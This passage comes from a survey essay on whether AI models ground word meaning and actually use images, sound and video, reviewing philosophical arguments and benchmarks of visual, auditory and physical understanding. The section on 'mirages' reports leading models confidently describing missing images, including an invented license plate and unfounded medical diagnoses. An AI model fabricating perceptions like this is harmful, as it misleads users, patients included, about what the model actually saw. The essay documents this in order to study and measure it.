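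Another objection is that a model trained only on text may not need images for its words to refer to things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having perceived either, because they belong to a community whose use of the names goes back to someone who had contact with the thing or person. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference in the same way. Harnad's account suggests the reply that a person who learns "Andromeda" from others already knows what lights in the sky look like, whereas a language model would have to inherit the reference of every word.

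### Why text might secure reference when images do not

Coelho Mollo and Millière take a position between these camps. They agree with Harnad that a representation needs a real connection to the world, but deny that a camera is necessary or sufficient to provide it. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What a representation of "dog" is connected to |
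|---|---|
| Referential | actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | representations of how dogs look, sound or feel |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | stored facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding reaches the dogs themselves. The others connect representations to more representations, or assume that something else already has a meaning.

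Coelho Mollo and Millière then adopt two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things. First, an internal state has to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The information can pass through a long chain. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but their word for it is connected to people who have, and human-written text gives a language model similar indirect links.

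Second, evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carries that information. This gives the state a function, and therefore a way to be wrong. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent anything. Cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because edge detection helped earlier animals survive, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

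Ordinary next-word training seems to meet only the first condition, since it rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Developers then train chat models further on people's judgments of their answers. Suppose a model sometimes gives the capital of Australia as Sydney and sometimes as Canberra, and the judges prefer Canberra because it is correct. This training strengthens the internal states that led to the right answer, which is right because of a fact about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states acquire the function of tracking the world. More tentatively, they think next-word training alone might be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where a model has to track the pieces to predict legal moves.

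In their 2023 version, they denied that CLIP's training gives its internal states a function that concerns the world beyond pictures and captions, because they saw no obvious way for matching the two to do so. CLIP connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, which is sensorimotor grounding, but on their account CLIP doesn't refer to dogs. A text-only chat model that has learned from judgments of accuracy could therefore refer to things even when a model with vision does not.

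The contrast between CLIP and chat models is less sharp than its proponents suggest. If most captions are accurate, CLIP gets better at matching them by representing whether a picture shows a dog, much as a game model gets better at predicting moves by representing the board. Training does reward CLIP for a false match when someone has captioned a wolf "my dog", but judges of chat models also reward falsehoods that they believe. In both cases the facts affect training through people's beliefs, although a judge told to look up the answer provides a stronger link to the facts than a stranger's caption.

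Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion also applies to fewer models than it first seems to. They never claimed that images prevent reference, and they expected a multimodal model to achieve reference if developers also trained it for accuracy. In a blog post about the final version of their paper, which appeared in 2026, they describe models that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together as the most interesting new cases. Training preserves some internal states in these models because those states help the robot choose successful actions.

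A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also adjust simple industrial controllers until they guide a machine successfully, so these controllers would seem to meet the same standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that reference is common, because they don't treat it as a sign of a mind. A cell that detects edges represents them without understanding anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) criticizes this position, questioning what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

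### What evidence could bear on these arguments

Researchers can measure some of what the senses add by training the same network with and without images and comparing the results on facts that people rarely write down. The studies of blind adults suggest that a text-only model should do worse on the colors of particular animals than on why two bananas are likely to be the same color. Gupta and Pruthi's distinction also suggests a test. Researchers could give a marble version of the domino computer to a model that has learned to predict the original, or ask the model to explain which step of an unfamiliar proof is the key one.

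Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations between a model's internal states, so good answers alone can't confirm their theory. Researchers have to examine those relations directly and compare them with the ones that people's judgments reveal. If a model gave good answers but related "cup" to other concepts in a way no person would, it would lack the human-like meaning that Piantadosi and Hill attribute to it.

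Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires evidence about training. Researchers could take two copies of a model, reward one for true answers and the other for agreeing with an almanac full of errors, and look for internal states that come to track the facts only in the first. The account also implies that if a network with exactly the same settings as the first copy came together by accident, its internal states would refer to nothing, because it had no history of training. No test of behavior could check this, since both networks would give the same answers to every question.

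Such tests have even less bearing on Searle's argument, because he assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. He accepted that people would reasonably attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until they learned that it was running a program. Evidence against him would have to come from a theory of how brains produce understanding, one showing that any system with the right organization could produce it too. Chalmers's pure thinker is equally hard to test for, because someone who believes that thought requires senses can accept every answer such a being gives and still deny that it is thinking.

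## Do models use what they see and hear?

Searle's thought experiment allows the man in the room to give perfect answers, but actual models make mistakes, which help show whether their answers depend on the images and sounds they receive. If predicting words, sights and sounds builds a model of the world, AI models should rely on an image whenever the text leaves the answer open, and larger ones should do so more. LeCun's view suggests that models will keep having trouble with details people see but rarely describe, such as the exact curve of an edge, because keeping those details does little to help a network output words. People who think language already contains much of what a model needs would expect models to answer many questions about pictures correctly without the pictures.

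### Taking the picture away

The basic control is to ask a model the same questions with and without the images, and to count only the difference in scores as evidence that it uses the images. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly with the images and 60 without them. Only 20 points then count as evidence. Without the images, the model could get about 25 questions right by random guessing and many more from clues in the questions.

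The 60 correct answers don't prove that the model ignores images when it has them. Someone who would guess that a banana is yellow may still look at it before answering. The difference also shows only the net effect of the images, which might have corrected 28 wrong answers and made 8 right ones wrong.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, applied this control to leading models of late 2025. They also sent 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, with no image attached. A person would reply that there was no image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number BYR 3342 from a Texas license plate that didn't exist. When asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart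 muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. The researchers call such an invented image a mirage.

Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction, made mirages more frequent. Most models then described the missing images 90 to 100 percent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one medical image was attached, attached none, and asked for a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model diagnosed diseases much more often than it reported normal findings, and the diseases included emergencies such as heart attacks. But the prompt was misleading, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would invent a disease for a user who forgot to attach a scan.

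Mirages show that these models don't reliably check whether they have an image, but the models may still use the images they do have. In training, a question about a picture probably almost always comes with the picture, so a network has little opportunity to learn to report a missing one.

The benchmark results bear more directly on whether models use images. Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report that models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their scores when the images were gone. The study's figures for three of the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and MicroVQA, which covers microscopy, give these results:

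| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Difference | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 50% | 18 points | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 28 points | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 36 points | 55% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 45% | 19 points | 71% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 18 points | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 37 points | 47% |

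The researchers say that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. But in their own figures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 percent on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them. These figures come from a separate part of the study, which might explain the mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor with images and worse without them. This is the result to expect if the argument from prediction is right, although the newer model may just have declined to answer more often when it had no image.

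In *Mirage*, researchers tested a small language model that can't process images on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They first trained it on 100,000 of the questions and answers, without the X-rays. On new questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The result reveals patterns in how the questions were written, which the small model, unlike the radiologists, had a chance to learn. This is strong evidence against using ReXVQA to measure how well models use images, but it doesn't show much about how the larger models reached their answers.

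Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images, either with no comment or with a note that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess. The note lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the note in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The cause could also be a simpler effect of wording, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. In either case, developers who ask models to guess when they screen a test will underestimate how many of its questions need no image.

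As a remedy, the researchers discard every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but much of that reduction is due to luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58 percent of the questions (1 − 0.75³). The method also keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15 percent on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. The researchers recommend using the remaining questions only to compare the models involved in the filtering.

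### Looking for mirages inside a model

A model might also answer from the text when it does have an image, and its answer would look the same as one based on the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for traces of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They compared each model's answers with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, they labeled the original answer mirage-like. If it said it couldn't tell, they labeled the original answer grounded.

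The two groups of answers might differ in topic, and a probe could learn the topic instead of the behavior. The researchers therefore paraphrased each question four times and kept cases in which one version led to a mirage-like answer and another to a grounded one, so that both answers concerned the same image and nearly the same question. Simple probes on the model's main sequence of representations distinguished the two kinds of answer with 57 to 75 percent accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier given only the wording of the answers mostly did worse, though on one benchmark it came within about a percentage point of the probe.

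Another probe used how the model's representations changed when the researchers added the image, and it reached 97 percent on a set of radiology questions. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing answers with and without the image, and the probe received information from both. It may mostly have detected cases where the model refused to answer without the image.

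Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from clues in the text and another in which it forms something like a false image and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on the radiology questions, which give few clues. On that benchmark, 98 percent of the questions that led to mirage-like answers seemed to need the image, compared with 58 percent on MMMU-Pro. The proposal would also lead one to expect more accurate probes when they were trained only on questions that seemed to need an image, but this training didn't improve them. The researchers call their proposal a hypothesis, and they haven't altered the representations to see whether a model's answers change. The modest accuracy of the ordinary probes is reasonable evidence that some trace of the behavior exists in these two models.

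### Tests that are hard to guess

Test developers can reduce guessing by screening the questions in advance. The data company Scale AI accepted a question for its VISTA test only if a model failed it both with and without the image. But choosing questions that a model has already failed also guarantees low scores at first.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, used puzzles that need almost no knowledge. The 388 questions involve tasks such as following one line through a tangle or finding the odd shape among many similar ones. About two-thirds require a written answer rather than multiple choice. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. Counting the blocks in a stack, some of them hidden, was especially hard. Gemini answered 20.5 percent of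 these questions correctly, while the adults made no mistakes.

The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children. Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 percentage points lower than six-year-olds. That difference is only four questions, and the children all came from one school population, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap. The result for adults is more reliable because they answered the full set.

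While *BabyVision* tests what is visible in a picture, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people can infer from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars or why someone stops running after a bus. Scale AI and the company Elorian developed the test, which has 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with videos, selected from 3,466 drafts. Reviewers rejected any task that needed expert knowledge or that someone could answer immediately by enlarging a detail.

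People answered 93.1 percent of the tasks correctly, while the best of the study's 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent. By late October 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4 percent, a lead well within the margin of error. The task selection somewhat favors people, because the reviewers dropped any task on which they disagreed about the answer.

The control gave a much clearer result on this benchmark than on the older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent with the images and videos and 6.6 percent without them. It kept 12 percent of its score, whereas the models in *Mirage* typically kept most of theirs. Without the images and videos, it solved only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. This is good evidence that a leading model does use what it sees, so its remaining mistakes can't all come from ignoring the image.

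Scientific images make a more practical test. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results on 161 tasks from a benchmark by the company Handshake AI. Models could run code and enlarge parts of an image, and a task counted only if the model solved it in all three attempts. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63. The strict scoring greatly lowers some models' results. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once but only 45 percent of them every time.

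These scores are harder to interpret when a model can run code. A model without native vision could use a program to measure the position and darkness of each band in a laboratory image, then work out the answer from the numbers. A correct answer would show that the model had obtained evidence from the image file, but not that it had perceived the image as a model with a vision encoder does. The difference may not matter to someone who wants a measurement from a laboratory photograph, but anyone studying what a vision encoder contributes has to compare results with and without code.

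Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), a related test developed by Google DeepMind, measures how well models do longer tasks with architectural drawings, engineering diagrams and medical scans. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 57 percent. That score is a weighted share of the harder grading criteria the model met across 200 tasks, so it isn't comparable with the percentages of correct answers above.

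### Where the information gets lost

One possible cause is the detail lost when software converts pictures and video into tokens. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on videos with up to 500 frames than with 10. Missing frames therefore hurt its performance, but even with 500 it remained far behind people.

The encoder can also preserve a detail that the language model then fails to use. In 2025 Stephanie Fu, Trevor Darrell and colleagues tested open vision-language models on tasks such as judging which point in a photograph is closer to the camera, and compared the models' answers with what could be read directly from their encoders. The complete models did much worse than the direct readings, and sometimes barely better than chance, so a better camera or encoder would not have been enough for these models at least.

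Chen and colleagues think much visual information is lost because models reason in words. In one of their puzzles, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to colored trash bins. In its written reasoning, Gemini described the cup's line as going left, down and along the bottom, and ended at the wrong bin. A person can keep their eyes on the line through each crossing. Written directions may fit two lines equally well at a crossing, and a single wrong turn can lead to the wrong bin.

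This explanation is plausible, but models also did poorly when they could draw their answers. The same researchers adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could mark the solution on the picture. The best of the three systems tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3 percent, and none of the three solved a single maze. The models and scoring method differed from those in the original test, so the comparison can't rule out a bottleneck in words, but it suggests that replacing words with pictures isn't enough.

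Having models reason more in words generally improved results in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but not always. On tasks about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 64 to 50 percent between two reasoning-effort settings. When Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, they attributed 53 percent to misperceiving something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, 41 percent to failing to infer something hidden, and only 5 percent to faulty logic. Different models also tended to fail the same task for the same reason, which suggests that the weakness comes more from the methods commonly used to build them than from how any one model was trained.

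Language priors, or what a model expects from text alone, are another cause. Altered pictures of familiar things reveal them well. A model can correctly say that an ordinary dog in a photograph has four legs without counting them, but if someone edits the photograph to add a fifth leg, the model has to count to get the right answer.

In 2025, An Vo, Anh Totti Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and colleagues used this method to test models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, board games and other familiar subjects. The models could give the usual numbers for these subjects, but counted correctly in only about 17 percent of the altered pictures. They typically reported the usual number instead, such as four legs for a five-legged dog or three stripes for a sports logo with four. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

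Comparing scores with and without images would not reveal this failure. A model needs the picture to recognize a dog, so removing it lowers the score on questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" But once the model has recognized the dog, it may answer from a learned association between dogs and four legs rather than by counting the legs in the picture. Developers have since replaced the models in that experiment, so the 17 percent figure describes systems from early 2025. The same method works for newer models, as long as the altered pictures are also new.

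### Hearing more than the words

The equivalent control for sound is to compare a recording with its transcript. Suppose an actor says "Great, another meeting" once with delight and once with sarcasm. A system that receives only the transcript has to give the same answer for both recordings, so it scores zero on a test that gives credit only for identifying both moods correctly.

The 2025 benchmark LISTEN separates words from voice in a similar way. It includes recordings in which the words and the voice express the same emotion, recordings in which they conflict, and recordings of neutral words spoken with feeling. The six audio models tested relied mainly on the words. When the words were neutral, the models tended to call the speaker neutral too, and they did little better than chance when only nonverbal sounds conveyed the emotion. These results are stronger evidence about whether models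 use what they hear than a high score on ordinary conversations would be, because in ordinary conversations the words usually match the tone of voice.

The closest evidence for newer models comes from Audio MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations that Scale AI introduced in December 2025. It uses 452 conversations recorded by 47 speakers. Some questions depend on a background noise or the speaker's tone, and others on whether the model noticed that the speaker had changed their mind mid-sentence. The test's developers found that models failed most often on these new kinds of question. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led at first with 54.7 percent, and Scale Labs later listed Gemini 3.8 Flash first with 60.4 percent. Among systems that answer aloud, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 led with 48.5 percent.

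These totals also include questions about remembering instructions and staying consistent, which a system could answer from a good transcript alone. The rise from 54.7 to 60.4 percent therefore doesn't measure how much hearing has improved. Separate scores for the background sounds and tones, compared with those of a transcript-only system, would be much more informative.

### Tools, human mistakes and newer models

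Defenders of current models argue that it is unfair to test them on a single look, because people lean closer and check again. Tools let models do something similar. One VIALS-AA task was to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot from its height in an image. GPT-6 Astra zoomed in fourfold and answered correctly in six steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, after cropping the region, measuring reference bands and drawing lines. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times but gave the wrong range, apparently because it used the printed label's position instead of the spot's.

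Tools also helped on a 388-task portion of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. With the agent software Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2 to 57.7. The best combination of model and software, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3 percent. The images had evidently contained much of the information the models missed without tools. But errors in which a model treated things that overlap in a picture as if they were aligned in space fell only from 102 to 101 across the four combinations tested. Enlarging a photograph of two parked cars doesn't show how far one is behind the other, which a person judges from the whole scene.

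People also make mistakes on visual tests. They score about 82 percent on the problems in Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench*, which involve imagining rotation, folding and movement. In *BabyVision*, adults found the matching pattern 80 percent of the time and recognized an unfolded cube 78 percent of the time. Perfect scores are therefore the wrong standard, and the pattern of errors is more revealing. If people and models shared a limitation, they would find the same tasks difficult, but the adults never miscounted the blocks that Gemini miscounted about four times out of five.

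The strongest evidence against pessimism about these models is how quickly they are improving. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent, Opus 5 scored 30.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2, and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6. Outsiders don't know how much of the improvement came from larger networks, different training data or a redesigned vision system. Still, the results make it hard to argue that language-based models have reached a limit in perception. They remain almost 40 points behind people on the test. Anyone can download the benchmark, and it will become less informative as developers train models on similar tasks.

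A private test with pairs of new images could do more to settle which view is right. The images in each pair would differ in one visible fact that people seldom mention, such as which of two tangled lines leads to a bin or whether a dog has an extra leg. A model would earn credit only if it answered correctly about both images, so it couldn't score by relying on expectations about the subject. Researchers would run the test with and without tools, and would also read the same facts directly from the encoder wherever a developer gave them access. Paired recordings with identical words would test hearing in the same way.

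If language-based models matched human accuracy on such pairs without tools, and kept doing so on new kinds of puzzle, that would refute the claim that predicting words can't teach a network to see fine detail. If the encoders kept improving but the answers stayed poor, the problem would be how the language model uses the encoder's output. LeCun would have a better case if the encoders and the answers both stopped improving well below human accuracy while a model trained to predict representations kept improving. Success on still pictures wouldn't show whether a model that sees the cup at the edge of the table can also predict how it will fall.

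## Do models learn how things move, or only how they look?

A person who sees a cup slide off a table expects it to speed up until it hits the floor, even if they have never seen that cup or table. If predicting sights and sounds builds a model of the world, large video generators should get this right too, and more footage should help them in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. LeCun's view suggests that their videos will look right long before the motion is right, and that models which predict representations will learn motion sooner. People who think language already contains much of this knowledge would expect a chat model to answer many questions about falling cups without watching one fall. But it might go wrong when a video shows something that texts give it no reason to expect.

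### Why a realistic video is weak evidence

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene of a burning match being lowered into a glass of water. When the video generator Runway Gen 3 continued the scene, a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match lit the candle. Every frame was sharp and realistic. Matches and candles often appear together in footage, so one would expect this mistake from a model that has learned which things go together but not what water does to a flame.

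To measure realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. Gemini picked out videos from OpenAI's first Sora only 55.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, yet Sora had the lowest physics score of the eight systems tested. A model can therefore make realistic-looking videos without getting the physics right. The study found no significant correlation between realism and physics, but with only eight systems, a correlation would have had to be stronger than about 0.7 to count as significant, so the two may still be related.

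Researchers therefore test models on physics more directly, in three main ways. They compare a model's continuation of a video with the real footage, ask a model what will happen next, or show it an impossible event and measure its surprise, as psychologists do with infants.

### Balls that speed up

Nobody outside the company that trained a generator on internet video can say which situations are new to it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem by training diffusion models from scratch on simple simulations. Colored balls rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and software measured how fast the balls moved.

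A model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 for rolling balls whose size and speed were within the training range. This was nearly perfect, since the measurement alone had an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more videos nor larger models reduced it consistently.

The model did much better with new combinations of familiar objects, provided it had trained on enough other combinations. The researchers built scenes of falling and colliding objects, each with four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations, and held back ten combinations for testing. After training on six combinations, the model generated physically wrong videos for 67 percent of the new scenes. The rate fell to 18 percent after training on 30 combinations and 10 percent after 60. Training on more combinations also meant training on more video,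 but the model trained on six made mistakes in only 3 percent of scenes of the kinds it had seen, so the main problem was probably a lack of variety.

To find out what goes wrong outside the training range, Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of balls rolling at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested it on slower balls. If the first three frames show a ball rolling at 1.5, it should keep that speed by the law of inertia. A model that copied the nearest training example would move it at 2.5. The generated balls did speed up toward the training range. When the training also included mirror images of the videos, so that balls rolled both ways, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the given frames.

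The researchers concluded that the model was imitating similar training cases instead of applying a rule. "Similar" can't just mean similar in velocity, because a ball rolling right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one rolling right at 2.5 than to one rolling left at 2.5. But a slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so its direction may be hard to tell from the pixels. Color mattered most. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

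The models did far better on gaps inside the training range than on cases beyond it. For collisions, even a large gap in the middle of the range did little harm. With enough footage, most everyday situations fall between examples in a commercial generator's training data, so the generator could handle them well without having learned a physical law.

These models were small, with at most 456 million parameters, and each was trained on only one simulated world. Those conditions do little to favor learning a law of motion over storing examples, so a large model trained on varied footage might not fail in the same way. Still, the experiment shows that a model can make near-perfect videos of familiar cases without having learned such a law.

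### Comparing generated video with real footage

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark by filming 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A video generator receives one frame or up to three seconds of video, usually with a written description, and has to produce the next five seconds.

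Software marks the pixels where something moves in the real video and in the generated one, then compares the two. If each video has 1,000 marked pixels and they share 500, the overlap is 500 of the 1,500 pixels marked in either video, or 0.33. One measure compares only where things moved, a second also compares when, and a third compares how much movement there was at each spot. A fourth measures the squared difference between the videos' pixels. Two real takes of the same experiment overlapped by only 0.68 on the most lenient measure, so the researchers scaled the score to give 100 to a video that matches the real one as closely as a second take does.

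The best system, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, while Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and Sora 10.0. VideoPoet convincingly continued a scene of paint smearing on glass but could not generate a ball dropping into a crate. Sora lost points partly because it cut to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions, not a physics error. The score also penalizes any outcome that differs from the filmed one, even if it is physically possible. Even someone who understood dominoes well couldn't predict to the pixel where each would come to rest, so a score of 100 does not represent human performance.

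*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One description mentioned a tennis ball rolling toward a rubber duck but not the ball's speed. The revised description adds that the ball hits the duck, which is clearer but gives away part of the outcome. The researchers also removed the unrelated movement, adapted the descriptions to each generator's preferred format, and gave every video equal weight in the score.

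On the revised test, six generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video first. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third after the audit, apparently because stray movement had inflated its score. Better descriptions alone raised Sora 2's original Physics-IQ score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera motion.

Sora 2's score also fell over time. With the old descriptions, it scored 40.6 on the revised scale in October 2025, 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the drop is much larger than the variation between later runs. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the system around it, so a score for a named product should include the test date.

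### One physical concept at a time

A scene with dominoes involves gravity, friction, support and collisions, so if a model continues the video badly, we can't tell which of them it got wrong. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes that each test one concept, such as whether an object continues to exist behind a wall. The researchers also measured physical constants in generated videos. To measure gravity, software tracked a falling object, fitted a curve to its positions and calculated the acceleration. On real footage, this method gave 9.78 meters per second squared, close to the true 9.81.

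The generators often produced a ball that followed a path of the right shape, a parabola, but with the wrong acceleration. If gravity in a generated video were 5 meters per second squared, a cup would take 0.55 seconds to fall from a 75-centimeter table instead of 0.39. Many viewers would accept the video, but a robot that learned to catch from such videos would close its hand too late.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested several versions of Nvidia's generator Cosmos. In two kinds of scene with hidden objects, the objects Cosmos 2.5 generated had overlap scores of 0.74 and 0.10 with the correct positions. An object's size and speed also affect the overlap, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap is hard to explain if the model has one general expectation that hidden objects persist. The version of Cosmos 2 with 14 billion parameters averaged 0.27 across all scenes, below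 the 0.32 averaged by the version with 2 billion.

*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse on scenes where physical laws act in turn than on scenes with one law. If a ball falls and then hits another, for example, the collision depends on the ball's position and speed at the end of the fall. The models also did worse on real footage than on simulations of the same laws, which is surprising because they learned largely from real footage. *Apple-π* attributes this gap mainly to trouble identifying and tracking objects under realistic conditions.

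### Asking what happens next

A chat model that produces only text can't continue a video, but it can choose among pictures of possible outcomes. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) divided a world model into two abilities, perceiving the present state and predicting the next one. Their benchmark, WM-ABench, includes questions such as which object is moving faster and which of four pictures shows the scene after a robot arm pushes something. The wrong pictures show what would have followed from a different push or a different starting position.

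Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average for perception, 68.8 percent, and Qwen2-VL had the best for prediction, 47.5 percent, where guessing would give 25. People scored between 78 and 100 percent, depending on the prediction task. Errors in perception explain little of the models' trouble with prediction. When the researchers kept only the collisions, slides and drops that the models had perceived correctly, accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points. In the published version, Gao and colleagues also report that the models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. Color also had an influence in the experiments with balls and squares. All these models are now obsolete, but separating perception from prediction still helps to locate a failure.

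*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on balance, levers and inertia. A lever balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides, so 300 grams at 20 centimeters balances 200 grams at 30. Any current chat model can recite this rule, but in this test the models had to get the weights and distances from a picture.

| Model | Balance | Levers | Inertia |
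|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 53% | 57% | 85% |

In the inertia tests, GPT-5 answered 95 percent of questions about an object's stability correctly, but only 60 percent of questions about its position. The scores differ in steps of about five points, which suggests there were roughly 20 questions of each type, so small differences between models mean little. Video generators in the same study often got the lever's final position wrong or ignored inertia.

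A model may still answer a question about an ordinary lever correctly by relying on text. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) addresses this by changing the physics in many of its simulated videos, so that gravity points in an unusual direction, surfaces are more slippery than normal, or balls bounce differently. In one question, the model must find the ratio between the heights of two successive bounces. If the ball leaves the floor at 0.9 times the speed at which it arrived, it rises to 0.9² = 0.81 of its previous height. The model has to get the 0.9 from the video because it can't be looked up in a textbook.

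The researchers gave each of 15,229 questions to the models without any frames, with the frames shuffled and with the frames in order:

| Model | No frames | Shuffled | In order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.7% | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.1% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.5% | 41.4% | 43.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 19 points from the frames, and 12 of those points depended on the frames' order, as would be expected if the model was following the motion. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 14 points, but only 2 depended on the order, so it must have relied mostly on what the frames show in any order. The OpenAI models could write much longer answers than the Qwen models, so it is unfair to compare the two companies' models, but each model's own results can be compared with one another.

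When asked which law was unusual, Qwen3.8-27B most often gave the answer that fits normal conditions on Earth, even when the video contradicted it. The model made this error less often when it saw the frames, but the Earth-like answer was still its most common response to questions about altered physics. It also kept choosing that answer when Zhang and colleagues moved it to another position in the list, so a preference for a particular position doesn't explain the error. Models made a similar mistake when they described a five-legged dog as having four legs.

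### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't say what they think will happen next, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one. In the impossible event, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen rises. If infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how researchers adapt this method to video models. The model predicts each part of a clip from what came before, and its prediction error serves as its surprise. If the error is 0.5 for the clip with the missing ball and 0.3 for an otherwise identical clip where the ball remains, the model passes that pair. Guessing would score 50 percent.

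Early in 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of the model that later controlled a robot arm. On an older benchmark, IntPhys, its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip than for the possible one in 98 percent of pairs. Models that predicted pixels and multimodal language models scored close to chance. This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's claim that a model learns more about physics by predicting representations than by predicting pixels, although V-JEPA scored only in the sixties on two other tests.

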